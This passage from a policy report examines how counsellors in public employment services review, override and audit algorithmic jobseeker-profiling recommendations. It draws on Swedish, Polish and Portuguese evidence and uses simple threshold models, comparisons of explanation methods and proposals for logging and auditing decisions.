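Suppose that correcting a promising jobseeker's profile is worth 20 to the counsellor, because it may help the office earn a bonus, and correcting a hard-to-place jobseeker's profile is worth 5. With c = 3 and b = 8, she needs to be 39% sure in the first case and 85% sure in the second. Hard-to-place jobseekers, who most need someone to notice an error, would then be the least likely to have it corrected. This remains a prediction, because the Polish studies describe how offices shared out help, not whose profiles counsellors changed.

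Volume targets are even more damaging, because they reward acceptance directly. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritised volume over accuracy. In the model, a reward of 5 for each accepted recommendation raises the threshold from 61% to 89%. With a reward of 7, the reviewer never overrides.

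Budgets also affect the decision, and may do so regardless of the reviewer's opinion of the tool. Werket's *Månadsrapport* (2024), a Swedish labour-market newsletter, estimated that the agency's new tool had placed about 268,000 people in the target group for coaching between May 2023 and April 2024, and that the agency had not referred 55.8% of them, up from 49.5% five months earlier. These figures are rough because the newsletter estimated the number of people from the number of times the tool ran.

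The government had cut the money for coaching in its autumn 2023 budget, so this is not necessarily the wave of overrides suggested by the headline "the computer says yes, but the agency says no". A counsellor with no places to fill can't follow a recommendation for coaching, even if she agrees with it. The service should therefore record referrals prevented by a lack of places separately, so that its override rate doesn't partly measure its budget.

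A 2025 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, also found that an employer's interests influence people who check AI advice. The EDPS summarises the study, in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about personnel and lending. Some participants received AI recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two AI systems, one designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests before fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

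This is a problem for any service that expects its reviewers to prevent discrimination, because they may share the priorities that produced it. Telling counsellors to "watch for bias" while judging their office on placements gives them two goals, and money is tied to the second. The experiment is less informative about how to fix this because, as the EDPS describes it, the researchers varied the advice people received but not their pay, their workload or what happened to them after a mistake.

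### Is it useful to make disagreement difficult?

The Swedish results suggest that many overrides are mistaken, so there is a case for making them take some effort. Counsellors would then presumably override only when they are fairly sure, which would remove the weakest overrides. Having to give a reason may also make them think. Rambjer suggests this as one explanation for why counsellors who cited a jobseeker's good chances did better than random selection, although these decisions also tended to come at follow-up meetings, which were longer.

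Whether friction helps depends on how accurate the overrides it discourages would have been. Suppose a counsellor doubts 100 recommendations. She correctly judges that 40 of them each have a 70% chance of being wrong and the other 60 each have a 50% chance. If friction means she overrides only when she is at least 61% sure, she overrides the 40, which on average corrects 28 errors and creates 12. If she needs to be only 44% sure, she overrides all 100, which corrects 58 and creates 42. Either way, the service makes 16 fewer wrong decisions than if she had accepted every recommendation, so friction saves some work without adding errors overall.

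The result changes if a missed error is three times as bad as a needless override. The net benefit is then 72 with the high threshold and 132 with the low one, so friction loses nearly half of what the counsellor could have achieved. But if she is overconfident, and only 20% of those 60 recommendations are really wrong, overriding them corrects 12 errors and creates 48. Friction is then worthwhile even if missed errors are three times as bad.

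Making overrides harder favours confident reviewers, who are not necessarily right. The experienced Swedish counsellor who said that the outcome of the tool "doesn't matter" would override it despite almost any hurdle, while the newcomer who wanted something to back up her own view would defer to it as soon as she had to fill in a form. A rule meant to stop careless overrides may therefore deter the people who were weighing the evidence without affecting the most stubborn.

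A written reason also does little if nobody acts on it. In Sweden, having a job lined up proved a far better reason for skipping coaching than a jobseeker's refusal. So a service could let counsellors override easily when they enter a checkable fact, such as an employer and a start date, and ask for a second opinion when the only reason is that the jobseeker doesn't want to go. It would have to check a sample of these facts, because counsellors will soon learn which reason is accepted fastest.

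Sweden's committee rule was at least partly a way to limit spending, rather than to catch poor judgement. The agency used the tool to control how many people received coaching as well as which people, and a counsellor who moved somebody into coaching was spending the agency's money. A spending limit is legitimate, but management can set one openly by telling each office how many places it has. If management enforces the limit through an approval rule instead, counsellors may conclude that the tool is always right about who needs coaching.

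### What a service can change

The EDPS's recommendations to organisations are mostly about working conditions. Reviewers should have stable jobs, enough time, and the freedom to override the system without fearing open or hidden consequences. When something goes wrong, the organisation should look for causes in the design, procedures and workload before blaming the reviewer. Training should cover how the system works, examples of its failures, what reviewers may do about them, and which kind of error matters more. A service could use these recommendations to make the AI Act's vague duty of support more specific, although the EDPS does not present them as an interpretation of the law.

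These recommendations don't tell a service what to do first. The model can at least show which way each change pushes. All the figures in the table start from the threshold of 61%:

| Change | New threshold | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Same paperwork for accepting and overriding | 44% | Takes time in every case |
| Reasons for a random tenth of all decisions | 44% | Leaves fewer reasons to learn from |
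| Protection for reasoned overrides (b falls from 8 to 2) | 42% | May excuse poor reasons |
| Second reviewer shares responsibility (b falls from 8 to 4) | 50% | Needs more staff |
| Second person must approve each override (c rises from 3 to 6) | 78% | Discourages correct overrides too |
| Protected time | 61% | Needs more staff |
| Reward of 10 for each correct decision | 55% | Requires knowing the right answer |

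*Equal paperwork* is the easiest option to introduce, but it takes a lot of time when counsellors accept nearly every result. One minute of writing would have taken up about a fifth of the average Polish profiling interview. Counsellors would probably paste in a stock sentence, and they would have less time for the conversation that might have revealed an error.

Sampling avoids most of this. If the software requires a reason in a random tenth of cases, whether or not the counsellor agreed with the tool, the expected effort is small and the same for either decision. The request has to appear after the decision, or she could avoid the work by changing her mind. Sampling is unsuitable for decisions that take something away from a jobseeker, who needs to know the reason in order to object. It would also make recurring gaps in the tool harder to spot, such as the Swedish tool's failure to recognise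 company directors.

*Protection from blame* addresses the fear that sampling does not remove. Under a workable rule, a counsellor who records a relevant fact and acts within her authority would face no sanction if the decision turns out badly. A service could instead balance the incentives by also blaming counsellors for errors they let through. In the model, a blame of 8 for each missed error lowers the threshold to 42%, as protection does. But it gives counsellors a reason to hide mistakes that the service needs to know about to repair the tool.

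A *second reviewer* can help or hinder, depending on when they become involved. Under what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, either one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision, or both assess the case separately without seeing each other's answer. Sending only overrides to the second person would recreate the Swedish committee. A service could instead send a random sample of acceptances and overrides, plus any case where the first counsellor asks for help. Separate assessments are better at revealing rubber-stamping, since the second counsellor can't copy the first, but they double the work in those cases.

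Protected time doesn't change the threshold for an override, but it gives the reviewer a better chance of finding evidence that meets it. It therefore works best combined with a lower threshold. If a manager forbids overrides, a counsellor with half an hour to spare will only become more certain that the profile is wrong, without being able to override it.

*Rewards for accuracy* pull the threshold towards 50%, because they reward a justified override and a justified acceptance equally. But the service has to know which decisions were accurate. Paying counsellors according to how many of their clients find work would again tempt them to favour clients who are easy to place. Seeded test cases are a better basis, since the service knows the right answer in advance. Airports already use a similar method, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and immediately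 shows screeners whether they caught or missed the item. In a job centre, this could start as private feedback without a financial reward, so that counsellors have less reason to hunt for the tests and neglect real clients.

Making several of these changes together can go too far. If accepting and overriding take the same paperwork and protection also cuts the blame from 8 to 2, the threshold falls to 17%, and counsellors would override recommendations they thought were probably right. That threshold is too low even for a service that considers a missed error three times as bad as a needless override. Services should therefore introduce one change at a time and check its effect before deciding on the next.

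### Testing a change before adopting it

The sizes of c and b are unknown for all of these services. Neither Poland nor Sweden varied one rule while keeping everything else the same, so their records can't be used to estimate how much equal paperwork or protection from blame would change on its own.

A fairly small trial could show whether changing one rule helps counsellors catch more wrong recommendations. The service would randomly divide its counsellors into two groups, change the rule for one group, and place the same seeded cases among both groups' real ones. Suppose counsellors now catch 30% of wrong recommendations and the service hopes to raise this to 45%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 160 wrong recommendations in each group, for example four for each of 40 counsellors. In practice it would need somewhat more, because decisions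 by the same counsellor tend to be similar. The trial would also have to include recommendations known to be correct, so that the service could compare how often each group wrongly rejects them.

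## Choosing what the reviewer is shown

A counsellor with the time and authority to disagree still has to choose which recommendations to doubt, and she does so largely from what is on her screen. The AI Act requires providers to let reviewers interpret the output correctly, but it doesn't prescribe a layout. A good display helps her override more of the wrong recommendations without overriding more of the correct ones. A display that only changes how much she trusts the tool leads her to override more of both or fewer of both.

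### A category or a score

A category is quick to read, which matters in a five-minute interview, but it hides how close the score was to the cutoff. Jonas and Leila are fictional Swedish jobseekers in their first months of unemployment, a stage at which the cutoff was 0.2. Jonas scores 0.19 and Leila 0.02, so both get the recommendation Intensive Support. Swedish counsellors saw the category without the score, so these two cases would have looked equally clear to them.

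In each interview the counsellor learns that the person has two years more experience in their occupation than the form shows. Suppose that correcting this adds 0.03 to each score:

| | Jonas | Leila |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Distance below the cutoff | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Original recommendation | Intensive Support | Intensive Support |
| Corrected score | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| New recommendation | Independent Search | Intensive Support |

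A counsellor who could see the scores would check Jonas's details carefully, because almost any small correction in his favour would change his recommendation. She could spend Leila's interview working out which programme would suit Leila. Without the scores, she has no reason to treat the two interviews differently.

The score alone would not have helped much, because it isn't a probability and means little without the cutoff that applies to the jobseeker. A "close to the cutoff" flag avoids both problems. If the software flagged every score within 0.03 of the cutoff, it would flag Jonas but not Leila.

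The score and the flag both show a counsellor which cases she can move across the cutoff by changing one answer, so the software should log any answer she edits after seeing them. A flag may also lead her to assume that the other cases need no attention. Leila's distance from the cutoff protects her only against small errors. If somebody entered her disability status or occupation wrongly, her 0.02 may be meaningless.

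### How uncertain the result is

A display of uncertainty should show the counsellor whether more information could change the recommendation. Suppose the tool's estimates have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chance of really belonging above the cutoff is then about 42% for Jonas and about one in 6,000 for Leila. A margin of error would show the counsellor that Jonas could belong in either category.

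Another kind of uncertainty remains even if the estimate is exactly right. If a jobseeker has a 50% chance of finding work, checking the form won't show whether they will find it, though news of a job offer might. A label such as "confidence: 70%" mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so a counsellor can't tell whether to check the data or accept that the outcome is uncertain.

A service could show a frequency instead, such as "of 100 people with a similar score last year, 35 found full-time work within six months". Most people find this easier to understand than a probability, but its accuracy depends on the records used. Sweden's register missed many people who had found work, so a frequency based on it would have been too low. The frequency would also mix people who searched alone with people who had been on a programme.

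Counsellors may also respond to an uncertain forecast by substituting their own. The German evidence gives little reason to think theirs would be better. The screen should therefore show them what to check, such as the two or three entries that would change the recommendation if they were wrong.

### What a list of reasons tells the reviewer

Many designers try to help reviewers with a feature-based explanation, a list of the inputs that influenced the score most. SHAP, a popular method for producing these lists, uses cooperative game theory to divide credit for the score among the inputs.

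Suppose a model predicts an average risk of long-term unemployment of 30%. If it knew only that a man is over 56, it would predict 40%. If it knew only that he has been out of work for many months, it would predict 50%. Knowing both, it predicts 70%. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each contributes:

- Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 15.
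- Time out of work adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 25.

The shares add up to 40 points, the difference between his 70% and the average of 30%. They explain why the model produced 70%, but they can't show whether it is right. If a clerk entered the wrong start date for his unemployment, time out of work still appears at the top of the list. If the model learned a false pattern from poor records, the explanation reproduces it.

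The list also doesn't establish causes. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović warn in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) that people easily mistake a description of the algorithm for a description of the world. Being over 56 raised the model's output, but that doesn't prove that his age keeps employers from hiring him.

Even the ranking can be misleading, because SHAP splits credit between inputs that carry the same information. Suppose the developers add "months since last wage", which exactly duplicates time out of work. The prediction is still 70%, but age now gets 16.7 points and the two duplicates get 11.7 each, so age moves to the top although nothing about the man has changed. Wan and colleagues point out that this can hide discrimination, since adding inputs that depend on a protected characteristic may push that characteristic down the list.

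Sweden used a different method, LIME, which builds a much simpler model that roughly imitates the real one for cases similar to the jobseeker's. It then uses the simpler model to estimate how much each input mattered. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* (Berman, 2024), a linguistic study of the Swedish system, notes that LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction, and that the results of such methods often differ on which inputs matter most. Swedish counsellors saw ten ranked factors next to the recommendation, but some still told evaluators that they couldn't work out what had decided it.

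One way to get accurate reasons is to use a model simple enough to explain without imitating it. Denmark has used a decision tree with five variables, small enough to print as a flowchart. According to Berman, the Swedish agency's own tests put a linear model at 66% accuracy, against 68% for the neural network it deployed. A small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74%. On those figures, Sweden gained very little accuracy by using a model that nobody could explain exactly. A simple model can still be wrong, but a counsellor can see how it went wrong.

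### The Portuguese experiment

The most direct evidence on explanations in job centres comes from Portugal. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes how the country's employment service sorts unemployed people by their risk of staying out of work for 12 months or more, and how counsellors then assign help such as retraining or CV advice. Between October 2019 and June 2020, researchers added a new model there, trained on past records with 95 inputs, and tested whether explaining its results improved counsellors' decisions.

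The researchers randomly chose three of the six participating job centres to receive explanations. Counsellors at all six saw the model's category (low, medium or high risk) and the probability behind it. The 79 counsellors at the three chosen centres also saw six reasons selected by SHAP, while the 77 at the other centres saw none. For a high-risk result, the reasons were the six inputs that raised the predicted risk most; for a low-risk result, the six that lowered it most; and for a medium result, three of each. Each counsellor kept or changed the category and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

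*Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) reports that the explanations slightly increased counsellors' confidence but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions. Its qualitative analysis found that aversion to algorithms, trust, the counsellors' own rules of thumb and changing conditions for resolving uncertainty interacted. An earlier study by the same team, *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (2020), examined how counsellors perceived and used risk assessments, and whether they felt detached from the decisions or attached to them. It showed how complex it is for a public agency to realise the potential of data-driven decisions. A list of reasons presumably does little for a counsellor who feels that the decision belongs to the system, or for one who feels that it is entirely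 hers.

Two later analyses of the experiment suggest that the effect was larger in some cases than the small average indicated. In 2022, Wan and colleagues identified the seven characteristics that best accounted for counsellors' final assessments, including age and receipt of a social integration subsidy. Where at least four of the six displayed reasons matched this list, showing the reasons raised confidence by 0.28 points more than where none matched. So an explanation made counsellors more confident when it matched what they already seemed to believe. The difference was tiny in less extreme comparisons, at only 0.03 points when the comparison group had up to two matches. The list is also an imperfect measure of counsellors' beliefs, because they made their assessments after seeing the model's.

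*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) looked instead at a factor on which the model and counsellors disagreed. The model associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas counsellors tended to lower the risk category of graduates. Among the 5,728 high-risk results analysed, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without when college education was not among the reasons for the result, and about 14 points less accurate when it was.

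Most of the extra loss came from cases where counsellors changed the result. At the centres without explanations, the assessments counsellors changed were generally 43 points less accurate than those they kept, after allowing for the risk score. For jobseekers whose education would have been listed among the reasons, the gap was only 16 points, so counsellors may have had some good reason to doubt the model about graduates. At the centres with explanations, the gap for these jobseekers was 28 points. The researchers think that seeing "college education" listed as a risk drew counsellors' attention to that one disagreement and away from other relevant facts. This is plausible, but the experiment did not record what counsellors paid attention to.

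Each group had only three centres, so local differences could account for part of the effect. Accuracy is also a flawed measure here, because the assessment influences the help that follows. If a counsellor correctly rates a jobseeker as high risk and then finds him a course that leads to a job, the assessment counts as wrong. The pandemic also began halfway through the experiment and made long-term unemployment harder to predict from older records.

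### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

Over-reliance usually means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, the definition in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking. An explanation could reduce it by revealing a bad argument. In an experiment published in November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice with or without an explanation in ordinary language:

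| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The first difference is statistically significant and the second is not. Explanations therefore made participants reject less of the correct advice, but participants accepted about 60% of the incorrect advice with or without explanations. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect.

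Suppose counsellors behaved like these participants when they reviewed 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, with two possible decisions in each case. Without explanations, they would reject about 271 correct recommendations and accept 60 wrong ones, making 331 wrong decisions. With explanations, they would make about 291, compared with 100 for the tool alone. Explanations might still be worthwhile for a service whose counsellors reject too many good recommendations, as Sweden's apparently did, but they would be a poor remedy for rubber-stamping.

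Earlier experiments on explanations had mixed results. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites one in which explanations increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, and another in which they improved understanding without changing reliance. Letting people question the system can work better than a fixed explanation, but it can also increase over-reliance when the system is wrong. Long written explanations are particularly risky because people tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic, according to the research that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reviews. Language models now make such text very easy to produce.

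The EDPS lists the idea that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight among its "flawed assumptions", but it also recommends that systems give explainable decisions. These positions are compatible because an explanation can help a reviewer find a particular wrong entry even if it does not make her better at spotting errors in general, and the jobseeker needs an explanation to object.

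This is a reason to show the value of each input along with its name. A counsellor who sees "unemployed since 4 January" instead of just "unemployment duration" can ask whether the date is right. Before adopting even this change, a service should test it on seeded cases, some with correct recommendations and some with wrong ones. If showing values raises acceptance of both equally, it has made the tool more persuasive without helping counsellors tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

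### Known limits of the tool

A counsellor also needs to know where her own information is likely to be better than the tool's. Wan and colleagues recommended in 2022 that services teach staff how the algorithm works in general and where it falls short, and explicitly discourage them from treating the reasons it lists as causes.

A general warning won't achieve much. Knowing the model's overall accuracy would not have helped Swedish counsellors decide which of its predictions to doubt. An experienced counsellor who already ignored the tool might have taken the figure as permission to keep ignoring it, and a newcomer might not have known how to use the figure.

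A tool's limits are more useful to a reviewer when they are phrased as questions about the person she is assessing. A Swedish screen could have shown: "This tool does not know about job offers. Does the person start work or studies within 90 days?" Counsellors already had to ask something similar, but putting the question next to the recommendation links the missing fact to the decision it should change. A note that the model relies heavily on postcodes could appear only when the person's education and experience differ sharply from those of their neighbours.

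Warnings like these lose their effect if they appear in every case. They also go out of date, so a service that replaces its model, as Sweden's did in 2023, needs someone responsible for rewriting them.

Counsellors also have limits, and usually nobody points these out to them. The Portuguese counsellors received no feedback on whether their assessments were accurate. Wan and colleagues (2024) argue that counsellors should learn about their own errors as well as the algorithm's. Otherwise, a counsellor who has wrongly lowered graduates' assessed risk for years has no reason to stop.

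### Asking for the counsellor's judgment first

Most screens show the recommendation as soon as the counsellor opens the file. The alternative is to ask for her own judgment first, then show the recommendation, then ask for a final decision. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system and use it widely because the difference between the two judgments measures how much the advice influenced the person. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction and rated their confidence in it, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made and rated a second prediction.

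Recording a counsellor's first answer as well as her final decision would be valuable to a job centre. The centre could then distinguish counsellors who defer to the tool, always switching to its recommendation, from those who ignore it and never change their first answer. If only the final decision is recorded, both might appear to mostly agree with the tool.

People who judge a case before seeing the system's output are still influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, experts made a baseline assessment before they saw the AI's. In their final assessments, they gave only slightly more weight to their own first judgment than to the AI's recommendation. An expert who first estimated 20 and then saw an AI estimate of 40 would typically have settled on a little under 30. The AI's influence was stronger under time pressure, which is normal in many job centres.

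Moving halfway can be reasonable. If two estimates are about equally accurate and err for different reasons, their average is usually better than either. But a recommendation is often a choice between two or three categories with no halfway point, so the counsellor has to choose one.

A counsellor who types "needs no help" before seeing the tool's recommendation may defend that answer against advice she would otherwise have considered. *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although in one of the studies it cites, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. So asking for the counsellor's judgment first suits newcomers who defer too readily better than veterans who barely look at the tool.

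Having counsellors enter an answer before they see the recommendation also takes time. Two extra minutes in each of the 65 daily interviews at the understaffed Polish office would add up to more than two hours a day. Under that pressure, counsellors would soon enter whatever answer got them to the recommendation fastest.

A quicker version is to ask counsellors first for facts rather than a forecast. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, find that counsellors in Flanders appear to hold valuable private information about jobseekers. A service should want to record this information before the tool can influence it. The software could hide the recommendation until the counsellor has entered whether a job is lined up, whether the registered details are correct, and what the jobseeker wants. It could ask for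 a full first decision in only one in 20 interviews, chosen at random, which would take the Polish office under seven minutes a day and still show how much the tool changes decisions.

### What the jobseeker needs to know

A reviewer needs an explanation that helps her decide where to look for errors. The jobseeker already knows much about his case and needs to see what the service believes about it, so that he can correct any mistakes. Berman's study shows how badly an explanation can serve that purpose.

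When Swedish counsellors placed someone in the privately run coaching programme, the agency sent that person a letter generated from a template. The letter said that the agency had used statistics to assess how close the person was to the job market, and it listed four factors, such as unemployment history and city of residence. People the agency turned down received written reasons only if they asked.

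The letter listed the factors but not their values. A jobseeker couldn't see from it how long the agency thought he had been unemployed, or whether his city had counted for or against him. The letter also left out the cutoffs, which the agency adjusted partly to control how many people it enrolled. A jobseeker who was refused because the agency had moved a cutoff might never learn the reason.

Some of the factors were misleading. The template always put length of unemployment first, whatever its real importance. The others came from the model's estimate of the person's chance of finding work, which was only part of the decision. In Berman's example, a 50-year-old has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40% chance of finding a job, and the system classes them as too near the job market for coaching. Even if age had lowered the estimate, the explanation could list it as a factor,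 and the reader would conclude that being 50 had made the person more employable.

The agency also told counsellors not to edit the text, so the letter could not contain the counsellor's own reasons. This is awkward in public administration, where caseworkers must be able to explain their reasoning. *Decision-supporting algorithms in the public sector* (Næsborg-Andersen, Hammerslev and Ullits, 2023), a Danish study of risk assessments for newly unemployed people, describes the same tension with algorithms that put output before reasoning.

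Berman contrasts the letter with one from Sweden's Social Insurance Agency about reduced sickness benefit. The agency's letter gives the rule, how many hours the person has worked and since when, and the agency's conclusion. The recipient can reply that the hours are wrong, or that the agency has misunderstood what those hours show about the ability to work.

An employment service could send jobseekers a similar summary before the interview, when an objection can still affect the decision. Jonas's might read: "You are looking for full-time work as a cook. You have no experience as a cook. You have been unemployed since 4 January. Based on this information, you are just inside the group we suggest a training programme to." Jonas replies that he worked in a school kitchen for two years. The counsellor asks for the employer's name, corrects the form and reruns the tool. His score rises from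 0.19 to 0.22, which changes the recommendation to Independent Search.

Jonas then objects to that too. The restaurants near him need cooks in the evenings, when he looks after his daughter, and he would like to retrain for a job with daytime hours. The tool has no input for this, so rerunning it won't help. But the counsellor now knows something that may justify an override. Before deciding, she can ask which hours he could work and check whether local school kitchens are hiring.

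If Jonas instead objects that the 0.2 cutoff is unfair, the counsellor can't settle that in an interview. She should record the objection and pass it to the people who set the cutoff, who may learn something if hundreds of jobseekers make the same complaint.

Telling jobseekers more makes it easier to game the system, as some Polish jobseekers did after the questionnaire leaked. But the Polish ministry's secrecy also stopped honest people from correcting mistakes. A service can instead check the most important answers against payslips or its own records. It could also let jobseekers test whether changes such as moving to Stockholm or finishing a degree would alter their estimate, a feature Berman considers technically trivial. The screen would need a clear warning that a higher score doesn't guarantee a better chance of work, because the model has only learned which people tended to find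 jobs.

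## Auditing overrides against outcomes

A service can give its counsellors authority, time and a well-designed screen and still not know whether their overrides help anybody. To find out, it has to compare their decisions with what later happened to the jobseekers. Such an audit has seven steps:

1. Record every recommendation, decision, reason and outcome.
2. Calculate the override rate separately for each direction.
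3. Sort the reasons into categories.
4. Compare outcomes with an estimate of what would have happened under the tool alone.
5. Re-examine a sample of cases in which the counsellor agreed with the tool.
6. Insert seeded test cases.
7. Give the results to the people who can act on them.

Rambjer's study of Sweden in 2022 is a worked example of the first four steps, including the trouble that missing records cause.

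### What to record and how long to keep it

The record has to show what the tool proposed before anybody changed the data, as well as what the counsellor decided. For Karin's first meeting, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and cutoff | 2022 model, cutoff 0.2 |
| First score and recommendation | 0.31, Independent Search |
| Changes to the data | Occupation wanted: travel agent, now warehouse worker |
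| New score and recommendation | 0.24, Independent Search |
| Decision | Search alone |
| Reason | Nothing in the interview spoke against the recommendation |
| Outcome | Programme starts and full-time work, month by month |

The Swedish agency's software had no field for the decision, so Rambjer counted people as assigned to a programme if they started one within three months, if the counsellor referred them to a local office, or if the tool recommended coaching and the counsellor recorded no override. Everyone else counted as searching alone. These rules will misclassify some people, such as a jobseeker whose counsellor approved a welding course that began in the fourth month. Recording the decision in its own field would have prevented these errors.

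Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, kept even fewer records. It finds candidates for employers through a commercial search platform. An analyst turns the employer's wishes into keywords and filters, runs the search and picks a shortlist from the results. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency had no record of the keywords, the candidates whom the search left out or the analysts' reasons, and it did not systematically collect employers' decisions. The vendor did not disclose how the platform matched and ranked people. The audit could therefore measure gaps between groups, but not whether they came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts.

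Article 26(6) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its *Article 26*, requires deployers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The European Commission's online guide, also titled *Article 26*, mentions only the six-month minimum, so a service that relies on it might delete everything after six months. That is too soon for a profiling tool, because employment outcomes can take a year. If the service deleted Karin's logs in September, nobody could connect her March decision with a job she found in November.

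Suppose a service audits one calendar year of decisions, follows each jobseeker for 12 months and waits another three months for the tax records. The oldest logs will then be 27 months old. Data protection law doesn't let a service keep personal data longer than it needs them, so the service should record this calculation to justify keeping the logs that long. It can also replace names with codes and delete free-text notes after categorising them.

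The legal duty to keep logs covers only those that the system generates automatically and the deployer controls. These may not include a counsellor's reason for an override, and they won't show whether the jobseeker found work months later, so the employment service has to collect both itself.

### Override rates in each direction

Swedish counsellors overrode 13.5% of recommendations on average. This counts only the choice between a programme and searching alone, so a move from coaching to training is not an override here. The average combines two very different rates:

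| Recommendation | Decisions | Override rate | Overrides (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 118,618 | 9.3% | 11,000 |
| A programme | 12,087 | 53.7% | 6,500 |

Counsellors were nearly six times as likely to reject the tool's recommendation when it was a programme as when it was searching alone. Most overrides still put people on programmes, because the tool recommended searching alone far more often. Counsellors put 12.6% of jobseekers on a programme, compared with about 9% if they had always followed the tool.

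When the tool recommended spending money on somebody, counsellors rejected the recommendation more often than not. They went along with it when it told them to do nothing, which is what they would have done with most newly unemployed people anyway. The 13.5% alone could therefore give the misleading impression that counsellors mostly trusted the tool.

Rambjer also compared people just above and just below the cutoff. The share the tool recommended for independent search jumped from zero to about 95% at the cutoff, but the share counsellors actually left to search alone rose smoothly across it. The recommendation therefore seems to have made no difference to the decision near the cutoff. Just below it, counsellors overrode about 70% of the recommendations for a programme.

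Any service with a cutoff can easily run this check. If decisions jump at the cutoff as much as recommendations do, that would suggest that counsellors follow the tool even in close cases, where they have most reason to think for themselves. If decisions don't jump at all, counsellors are deciding close cases without the tool. That may be sensible, since two people with scores of 0.19 and 0.21 hardly differ, but a service that bought the tool to decide such cases should know that counsellors aren't using it for them.

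### Sorting the reasons

Employment varied greatly with the reason Swedish counsellors gave for leaving someone to look for work alone. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from Rambjer's standard errors, and show how uncertain each difference from the random benchmark of 55.6% is.

| Stated reason | People | Full-time work within six months, compared with the benchmark |
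|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | +23.5 points (± 2.4) |
| High chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points (± 4.3) |
| Jobseeker declines the programme | 195 | −32.0 points (± 5.9) |
| All overrides to searching alone | 6,607 | −1.1 points (± 1.6) |

The total in the last row can't be distinguished from zero. It appears to include people whom the tool had recommended for Intensive Support, where counsellors didn't have to give a reason. An auditor who looked only at this total would conclude that these overrides contained no information, even though some reasons were very good signs and others very bad ones.

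Poor outcomes among overrides made for a given reason don't prove that those overrides were wrong. People who decline coaching might have done just as badly if they had been forced to attend. But their poor outcomes do justify calling them again after a month or two instead of waiting for the six-month follow-up.

The larger gap in the Swedish evidence is that nobody knows why counsellors made the roughly 11,000 overrides that moved people from searching for work alone into a programme. Counsellors didn't have to explain these overrides, even though they were the ones that cost the agency money. A service should ask for reasons for overrides in both directions.

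Reason codes are most useful when each one leads to a different response. Seven would cover most of what counsellors do:

- *The record is wrong.* Correct it and rerun the tool.
- *The tool lacks a fact.* Consider adding the fact as an input.
- *The forecast seems wrong.* Compare it with the outcome later.
- *The programme would help this person unusually much or little.* Test this with experiments, since outcomes alone can't settle it.
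- *The jobseeker objects.* Record the objection in the jobseeker's own words.
- *A rule leaves no choice.* Build the rule into the software.
- *No place is available.* Leave the case out of the override rate.

Two people should independently code the same hundred or so free-text reasons before the service relies on the categories. If they often disagree, the categories are too vague.

### The outcome nobody sees

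Comparing people whose recommendation the counsellor changed with those whose recommendation stood doesn't show whether overrides helped, because counsellors choose whom to override. About 79% of the people with a job lined up were in full-time work within six months, but leaving them alone didn't cause that. Similarly, if a counsellor sends a man on a course because he mentioned a drinking problem, and he is still unemployed in the autumn, the course may have done him no harm.

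Any such comparison runs into the selective labels problem, which is that the decision determines which outcomes, or "labels", anyone can observe. Statisticians often handle missing outcomes by comparing people who look alike in the records, but this works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A counsellor who has talked to the jobseeker for half an hour knows things that aren't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this situation the data may yield only a range of possible answers, and gives the extra assumptions that would produce a single one.

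Such a range is easy to calculate but often too wide to be useful. Suppose the tool would leave 100 people to search alone, but counsellors put ten of them on a programme. Of the other 90, 51 find work. Had all 100 searched alone, between 51% and 61% would have found work, depending on how many of the ten would have succeeded. A range that wide cannot reveal a difference of one or two points between counsellors and the tool, and Rambjer's own bounds were largely uninformative for this reason.

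### Estimating what the tool would have achieved

Rambjer narrowed the range by using the fact that Swedish jobseekers couldn't choose their counsellor, so each counsellor saw a nearly random sample of them. When she checked this against the records, age, education, disability and earlier unemployment were strongly related to a jobseeker's score, but together they had no significant relation to how often the jobseeker's counsellor overrode the tool or left people to search alone.

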